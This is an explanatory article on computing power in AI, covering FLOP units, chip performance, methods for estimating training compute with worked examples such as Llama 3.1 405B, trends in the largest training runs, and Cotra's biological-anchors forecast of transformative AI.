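# Transformative AI and compute: estimating how much computing power advanced AI needs, and governing its supply

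## What compute is, and why it is used to forecast and govern AI

In AI research, compute, short for computing power, can mean either the amount of calculation that goes into a model or the speed at which machines can calculate. Forecasters use it to estimate when AI could change the world economy as deeply as industrialization did. Governments use it to decide which models are subject to legal requirements and which countries may buy which chips. Both use compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because it is easier to measure than the other things a developer needs, such as good data and good ideas.

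### Operations, and operations per second

The unit for an amount of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The unit for speed is the FLOP/s, one such operation per second. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, a four-part series of online essays, Lennart Heim (2021) compares an amount of compute to a distance, which doesn't tell you the travel time unless you know the vehicle. Many authors write FLOPs for the amount and FLOPS for the speed, which are easy to confuse. Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which is an amount despite its name. It equals 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

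An H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick for AI hardware, performs about 10^15 operations a second. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Heim, which would take a single H100 almost 12 years at full speed. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases on AI, is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly 1,400 times as much as GPT-3 and would take one H100 about 16,000 years, so developers spread the work over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

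The chip's speed of 10^15 FLOP/s means little without the number format and the rule for counting operations. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists about twice that speed, 1,979 teraFLOPS (1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s), for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero; without it the speed is 989 teraFLOPS. The same chip reaches 67 teraFLOPS in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 3,958 in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. As a rough rule, halving the precision of the numbers doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Authors also disagree over whether a multiplication followed immediately by an addition, which many chips do in one step, counts as one operation or two.

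### Logic, memory and interconnect

A computer's logic does arithmetic, its memory stores the numbers, and its interconnect moves them between logic and memory and from one chip to another. Any of the three can limit how fast the other two can work.

The H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers at two bytes each. Its logic can perform 989 trillion operations in that second, so each number has to be used in nearly 600 operations, or some of the logic sits idle. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers together, which reuses each number many times. Producing text one word at a time reuses them far less, so memory speed usually limits how fast the chip can work.

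Performance also depends on how fast data moves between chips. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes five chips. The link between neighboring chips carries 900 gigabytes a second, about a quarter of the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. Because this transfer is slower, ten chips do less than ten times the work of one.

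Analysts combine all this into a single number called utilization, which is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real training run achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800. That chip has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100, but they set its utilization below their usual figure because its memory and interconnect are worse. Memory and communication also matter when measuring the capacity of whole fleets. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports an index that adds memory and communication between chips to FLOP/s. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing speed alone grew 2.6-fold.

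### Training and inference

During training, a developer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Inference is running the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to answer queries or carry out tasks.

Training compute is the total number of operations performed to produce a model before anyone uses it. A larger model doesn't always take more of it. PanGu-α, a Chinese language model from 2021, had more parameters than GPT-3 but took about a sixth of the compute. Training compute also excludes earlier experiments and abandoned runs, which account for most of what developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, of which roughly 10% went to the final runs behind released models. They estimate 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two Chinese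 developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. Final runs would make up a somewhat larger share if measured in FLOP instead of money, because experiments keep chips less busy. Even so, a model's training compute is far less than the compute used to work out how to train it, and a rival who already knows what works can skip many of the experiments.

One answer from a model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but a popular product gives an enormous number of answers. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Because a single use takes so little compute, anyone who steals a finished model can run it with far less than its developer needed to make it, a problem for governments that Heim pointed out early.

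### What scaling promises

Scaling is the idea that using more compute well makes models more capable, and that the improvement is predictable enough to plan around. Using compute well mostly means increasing both the size of the model and the amount of training data. Researchers describe the relationship between compute and capability with fitted curves called scaling laws.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted a regression to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. With developer and release period held constant, ten times the compute was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer. A model scoring 50% would move to 69%, and one scoring 80% would move to 90%.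 Each further increase of 2.2 times in the odds requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

But compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after controlling for who made each model and when. As efficiency improved, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50 between early 2023 and early 2025.

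The paper's headline figure for the frontier is much higher, at 80–90%. It comes from splitting up the fitted score of the best model in each period, with compute contributing 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That is little evidence to base the figure on. The paper also estimates that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. If the starting point is Llama 2 70B, at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, GPT-4.5 would have taken some 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the largest run known to Epoch AI. An overestimate of this growth would inflate compute's share. The direction of the result seems safe, since a second test, of mathematics, gave a similar picture, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

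A scaling law of this kind predicts average scores on a test. Nobody can use it to predict whether the next model will be able to run a laboratory or a company. It also does not establish the strong scaling hypothesis, the essayist Gwern Branwen's name for the idea that enlarging a suitable design is enough to reach transformative or superhuman ability. Heim found that idea more plausible after GPT-3, but presented it as a hypothesis.

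### Transformative AI

The term belongs to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since become Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer definition, which a system can meet in any of these ways:

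- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a change.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system can qualify without resembling a human mind or being good at everything. This distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can) and superintelligence (a machine that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain). For example, AI that only generated and tested scientific hypotheses could be transformative without being either.

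Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, people can confirm it only after the fact. The definition is also hard for newcomers, and Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered it misunderstood it. Many newer forecasts predict narrower events that an observer could check fairly quickly, such as the automation of programming, the automation of AI research, or a model completing tasks that would take a skilled person a stated number of hours. Programming could be fully automated for years before the wider economy changed much, so a predicted date for one of these events is not a predicted date for transformative AI. Readers who compare forecasts without checking which event each one predicts will see disagreements that don't exist.

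In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He based this mainly on long conversations with a few researchers. He relied little on hardware trends because he thought estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power had very limited relevance for forecasting what AI could do.

### Heim's series

By 2021 compute had become central to the study of transformative AI. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, had circulated a draft forecast based on how much compute a transformative model would need and when somebody could afford it. Heim, an electrical engineer on a Stanford fellowship, discussed that forecast and asked in the same series how governments could use compute to govern AI. The series took about 300 hours of work, and Heim labeled it exploratory.

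The case for compute starts from the three inputs to AI progress: algorithms, data and compute. Compute is the easiest to measure because it varies only in quantity, while algorithms and data vary in quality in many ways, and quality has no standard unit. In practice, compute was still hard to count because most publications did not disclose it, and Heim conceded that the dataset consisted mostly of best guesses.

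It was less clear how much compute matters relative to the other two inputs. Heim cited a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers to imagine that computing costs had fallen 5-fold over the previous decade instead of 20-fold. The median answer was that AI would have made half as much progress. But the question described a 5-fold fall as "around half as far on a log scale", so respondents may have mostly repeated the figure they were given.

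The series' most concrete result was the trend in compute used for the largest training runs. OpenAI had found in 2018 that this compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than 11-fold a year. Heim and collaborators gathered data on 57 systems from 1957 to 2021 and found a doubling time of 6.2 months since 2012, or a little under 4-fold growth a year. They got 3.6 months for OpenAI's original period, so the methods agreed and the slowdown came from newer systems. Only three of these had used more compute than the 2018 leader, AlphaGo Zero. Heim had left out one or two models built for efficiency, and including them raised the doubling time to about 7 months.

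Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, Heim's doubling time of 6.2 months predicts a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and OpenAI's 3.4 months predicts one of 7 × 10^28. Grok 4, in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. The prediction from Heim's rate was therefore within a factor of two, while the one from OpenAI's was too high by a factor of more than a hundred. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020.

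Heim made a fairly modest case for governing AI through compute. Researchers can design an algorithm to follow human intentions better, but extra compute just makes a system more capable, whether it is safe or not. Regulating access to compute could, however, influence who builds such systems. The hardware is bulky and few firms make it, which suggests that this is feasible.

### Compute required and compute available

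Heim reduced Cotra's forecast to one comparison. A transformative model becomes affordable in the first year in which

compute required ≤ spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

The left side is the training compute that such a model would need with the methods of a base year, which is 2020 for Cotra. On the right side, spending is the amount one developer will pay for a single training run, and FLOP per dollar is the computation that hardware delivers per dollar in the year of the run, after accounting for utilization. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed since the base year. The product of the terms on the right is effective compute.

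Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour, within the $1.50 to $3 range that Denain and Wu assume, and runs at a third of its peak speed. It then performs 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, or 6 × 10^17 per dollar. A billion dollars buys 6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4 took. If methods have improved tenfold since the base year, this is equivalent to 6 × 10^27 FLOP with the base year's methods. For an illustrative requirement of 10^30 FLOP, the developer falls short by a factor of about 170. The gap closes in a little over two years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and in nearly five if it grows threefold. Because nobody knows the requirement to within even a few factors of ten, Cotra used a probability distribution for it, which gives a probability for each year that the available compute is enough.

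Multiplying the terms assumes they are independent, but they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many efficiency gains depend on how much compute is used. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, and that growth may explain much of the progress that earlier estimates attributed to a steady stream of new ideas. If so, slower growth in spending or chip production would also slow algorithmic progress, and a limit on compute would hold back overall progress more than the equation implies.

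## Measuring the compute used to train a model

Analysts can estimate a model's training compute by counting the operations, based on the model's size and the amount of training data, or by multiplying the speed of the chips by the time they ran. Epoch AI explains in *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, that counting is usually more accurate because the hardware method often depends on a guess about utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that training actually used.

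### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the model first makes a prediction in a step called the forward pass. Nearly every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

The training software then works backward through the model's layers to find out how each parameter should change. In every layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's input, which it needs for the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, so the backward pass costs about 4 FLOP per parameter. Changing the parameters adds very little, because developers do it only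 once per large batch of tokens. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeated text each time the model sees it. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula 6ND gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23, and Heim gives a slightly higher figure of 3.6 × 10^23.

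Many newer models don't use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, those that a single token passes through. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times too much.

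The formula is also inaccurate when the number of operations isn't proportional to the number of parameters. For example, the table that turns tokens into numbers has many parameters, but the model looks them up rather than doing arithmetic with them. In the translation model of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper behind today's language models, such tables held over a quarter of the 213 million parameters. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP for that model, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. The tables hardly affect the estimate for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

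The formula also undercounts, because it leaves out the operations used in attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another. These operations increase with the length of the text. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the formula gives.

### Counting chip time

The hardware method needs no information about the model:

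training FLOP ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

The estimate must use the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training, which developers don't always report. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one chip, but its developers didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix circuits. Epoch AI notes that these missing details alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

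Large training runs typically achieve a utilization of 30% to 50%. Reported figures range from about 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model.

### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about this 2024 model to try both methods. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company gives 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

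6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is also the total that Meta reports. For the hardware method, Meta lists 30.84 million H100-hours on the model's information page. (The page also has a total of 39.3 million, but that includes two smaller models.) The chips ran in a 16-bit format, for which the H100's peak is 989 teraFLOPS, and Meta measured a utilization of 41% in the main configuration:

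(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.41 = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The second estimate, based on hardware, is 19% higher than the first, probably in part because of lost time. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by hardware faults, though the chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. If the chip-hours include the lost time, the hardware estimate falls to as little as 4.1 × 10^25.

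Attention explains much of the remaining difference. Adding NVIDIA's 9% raises the count from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.1 × 10^25. Meta's utilization figure seems to include attention, because it fell only to 38% when Meta trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens. At that length, attention takes more operations than all the parameters do, so a figure that excluded it would have fallen by at least half.

The two estimates don't match exactly, because Meta doesn't itemize the chip-hours. These may include the long-text stage, which used about 800 billion tokens, apparently on top of the 15.6 trillion. Even so, the estimates agree to within a fifth before any correction, which is very good for this field. Using the wrong line of the H100's specification sheet would cause a much larger error, since the 16-bit speed with sparsity would double the hardware estimate.

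### When the developer discloses nothing

According to Our World in Data, about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. For others, Epoch AI has to infer a figure from indirect evidence. It grades its estimates as confident, likely or speculative, meaning that it is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively.

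**Cluster size** is the most direct evidence. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 312 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster could have performed at most 6.1 to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Epoch AI estimates that the training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilization of about a third.

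If the number of chips is unknown, the power supply can be used to estimate it. An H100 draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, which gives nearly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI*, an online discussion, estimates the training compute of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest model line. It assumes 300 megawatts of power, enough for about 200,000 H100s, and three months of training in an 8-bit format at 40% utilization. The result is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. With 16-bit numbers it would be half as large.

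Researchers can similarly estimate compute from a model's training **cost** by assuming a price per chip-hour. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

**Price and speed** are some evidence of a model's size, but not of how much data it trained on. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output, according to the online notes *GPT-4.5*. If this means that GPT-4.5 has ten times as many active parameters, its training compute would be ten times higher with the same amount of data, but a hundred times higher if the data grew in proportion. The price also includes a profit margin that outsiders don't know.

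The speed at which a model produces text limits how many parameters it can have, because the chips have to read the parameters from memory to produce each token. Eight H100s can together read about 27 terabytes a second. If they produce 50 tokens a second for one user, they can read at most 540 gigabytes per token, or 270 billion parameters at two bytes each. But an outsider rarely knows how many chips serve a model or how many bytes each parameter takes, and some systems produce several tokens each time they read the parameters.

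**Benchmark scores** are the last resort for estimating training compute. Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range extending to a factor of 5. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because part of their performance comes from extra compute at the time of use. The estimates are also unsuitable for studying how compute affects scores, since that relationship is already built into them.

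Different methods can give very different results, and two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of about three. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The higher figure is more plausible because OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, described the project as "aiming for another 10x jump" and said that the compute it needed was not available in a single cluster.

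### What the total includes

Even with full information, analysts have to decide what to count.

Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can record up to twice the FLOP with the same chips in the same time. Some growth in recorded compute may therefore come from the use of lower-precision operations.

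The formula 6 × N × D normally covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what led to good results. Generating an attempt takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training on it takes another 6. If a developer generates four attempts for each one it trains on, every token used in training requires 14 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. The hardware method also needs adjusting, because chips run much further below their peak speed when generating text, so the usual utilization estimate of 30% to 50% would be too high.

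Leaving post-training out of an estimate of training compute used to make little difference. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). But the same article cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months.

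It isn't always clear whether a published total includes fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. Epoch AI's guide puts fine-tuning in a separate column, but Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes the same database and defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, makes it harder to decide which compute to count. Meta used the 405B model to improve its smaller Llama models during post-training. By the formula, the version with 8 billion parameters took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Including the compute used to train the 405B model makes the total more than 50 times higher. Both totals are defensible, so laws that set compute thresholds need a rule for such cases.

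The total normally excludes failed runs and experiments. Before training the 405B model, Meta trained a series of small models to choose its size, with compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. Even the largest budget was less than 1/3,000 of the compute used in the final run. Work lost in a crash is a borderline case because the hardware method includes it but the counting method doesn't.

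### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT before GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks.

The main reason was the reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024. With these, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimated that a developer could use them to cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with these techniques matched spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on ordinary post-training. The tenfold estimate is rough, based on limited data, and varies by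 benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, each slower and more expensive on a large model, and more high-quality training tasks. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and OpenAI apparently didn't want to wait. Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a 10^27 FLOP training run would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all purposes at the start of 2025.

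This account comes from outside the company and depends on estimates for both models, but it fits the evidence better than the popular explanation at the time, that pretraining had stopped working. When tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, GPT-4.5 scored about as well as expected for its compute, or better. Developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models. OpenAI still didn't need less compute overall, as its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

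Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute had started from a small base and couldn't keep growing so fast. Its estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is several times higher than any estimate for GPT-4.5.

### The largest runs and the trend

GPT-6 Astra has overtaken Grok 4 as the model with the most training compute among those Epoch AI has estimated. Our World in Data puts this at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 and about 25 times that of Llama 3.1 405B. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Many new models have no estimate, so a larger training run may already exist. Claude Mythos had one if the guess that it used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is right.

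Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The 90% interval is 4-fold to 6-fold a year, which compounds over five years to between about 1,000-fold and nearly 8,000-fold. For notable models of all kinds, training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

The record for training compute has grown much more slowly recently. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and estimated its total at 4.6 × 10^26. GPT-6 Astra came 19 months later and used about twice as much. Growth of 5-fold a year would have produced a nearly 13-fold increase over that period. Undisclosed runs or errors in the two estimates could explain some of the gap, but the shift toward post-training and the shortage of chips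 are reasons to think the slowdown was real. A trend fitted to data since 2020 would reflect such a slowdown only after a delay.

The largest models also aren't always the best. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure. Because the disclosure covers only most of the models, Mythos and a few others may have used more. The frontier-advancing models within the limit used at most about a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's compute.

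## Estimating the requirement from brains and evolution

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so analysts can't count its training compute as they can for Llama 3.1. They can use the human brain as a reference point, because it is the only system known to do what such a model would have to do. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated how fast the brain computes, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra used that speed to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model.

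### How fast the brain computes

The brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. His report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares four methods of estimating this number.

The most detailed method is to count the brain's signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Carlsmith allowed roughly 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives a range of about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method is to start with a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, and scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina in 1988 and arrived at 10^13 operations a second.

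Physics sets an upper limit, because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain's 20 watts are enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at body temperature. The last method, which Carlsmith relied on least, compares how fast brains and computers move information.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. If he is right, chips with the brain's arithmetic speed, such as the H100, have been on sale for years, and only the software is missing, which developers now produce by training.

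### From the brain's speed to a training run

To estimate the cost of training, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is short for transformative AI), multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the compute that the model uses per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For text, that amount is three or four words. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one training example. The term in brackets is the number of examples, which grows with the number of parameters, P. Cotra based the constants K and α on how data requirements had grown in existing models.

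Here is the calculation for a medium horizon, using central values:

1. **Brain speed.** About 3 × 10^14 synapses, each passing on a signal every three seconds, make 10^14 signals a second. At 10 FLOP per signal, that is 10^15 FLOP/s.
2. **Model speed.** Cotra multiplied this by ten, because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. F is therefore 10^16.
3. **Parameters.** Neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and Cotra assumed 0.1 to 10 runs a second, in line with human speech and reaction times. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters.
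4. **Examples.** With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14 examples.
5. **Horizon.** The middle of the medium range is 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds.
6. **Total.** 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra's own median for this case is about 3 × 10^34, lower by a factor of seven. She multiplied whole probability distributions instead of central values, which probably explains the gap.

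The fourth step's data estimate now looks too low. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Cotra's rule gives 3.3 trillion examples, but Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* also gives theoretical reasons for data to grow in proportion to model size, which would put α at 1. At Llama's ratio of about 39 tokens per parameter, the total would be 18 times higher.

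### Horizon length

The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word can be scored after every word, so its horizon is about a second or less. A model learning to run a company might need months before anyone could judge the result. The model has to run through each whole example, so training with a one-year horizon takes about 30 million times as much compute as training with a one-second horizon. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

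Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learn. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. A transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills as quickly as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write an algorithm that learned so efficiently, and expected them instead to train a model to become a good learner, an approach called meta-learning. Natural selection also produced good learners, but the advantage of learning well showed only in how many offspring an animal left, months or years later. By analogy, each example used to train a good learner might have to span just as long.

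But developers may be able to avoid this. People can reward behavior that they expect to help later, as adults do when they praise children for doing homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain these together. Sometimes a model does well enough without mastering the long-term part of a task. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20. It still beat people because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

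Real training would mix tasks with different horizons, and the average, or effective, horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the data goes to one-second tasks, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second tasks, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

### The six anchors

Cotra split the range of horizons into short, medium and long, and added three estimates that use biology in other ways. These six estimates are the biological anchors, and the weight of each is the probability Cotra gave it.

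| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain running for 32 years, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the human genome; 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^38 | 15% |
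| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | | | 10% |

These are the report's own figures, and summaries sometimes differ. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) puts the evolution anchor at 10^45.

The **lifetime anchor** starts from a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The total is 10^24 FLOP, only three times the training compute of GPT-3. Cotra raised this estimate about a thousandfold because machines need far more experience than people. For example, AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She then argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model. She therefore ruled out anything below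 the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP, which moved the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

The **genome anchor** is based on the size of the human genome, about 750 megabytes. Evolution searched through instructions of this size for building a brain, and researchers might be able to do the same with a model of 750 million parameters. Cotra was skeptical because, if this worked, training a model to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost less than $3 million in 2020, and nobody had managed it. Her neural-network formula gave a cost of about $200 million, which better explained why nobody had succeeded.

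For the **evolution anchor**, Cotra took the time since the first neurons appeared to be 10^16 seconds. She assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any moment and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing about 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. AlphaStar's entire training took less compute than these animals performed in one second. Cotra acknowledged that researchers could surely be less wasteful than natural selection, but she left the figure high partly to allow for anything the count had missed.

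She set the weights by judgment. She started from the long-horizon anchor, which she considered a conservative default, and gave an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. She could see how someone else might put that chance at a third.

### What the distribution claims

Adding up the weights from the lowest anchor puts half of the probability below roughly 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about a hundred billion times the compute used to train GPT-3. The medians of the six anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, and the spread around each median makes the full range even wider.

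Each probability is the chance that a given amount of compute would be enough with 2020 methods. In a comment on a critic's essay, Cotra explained this by imagining a team about the size of AlphaGo's, with two to five years and unlimited money for computers and data. The requirement is the compute this team would buy for its best plan. Better methods reduce the requirement every year, so comparing 3 × 10^34 FLOP directly with a 2026 training run would be a mistake.

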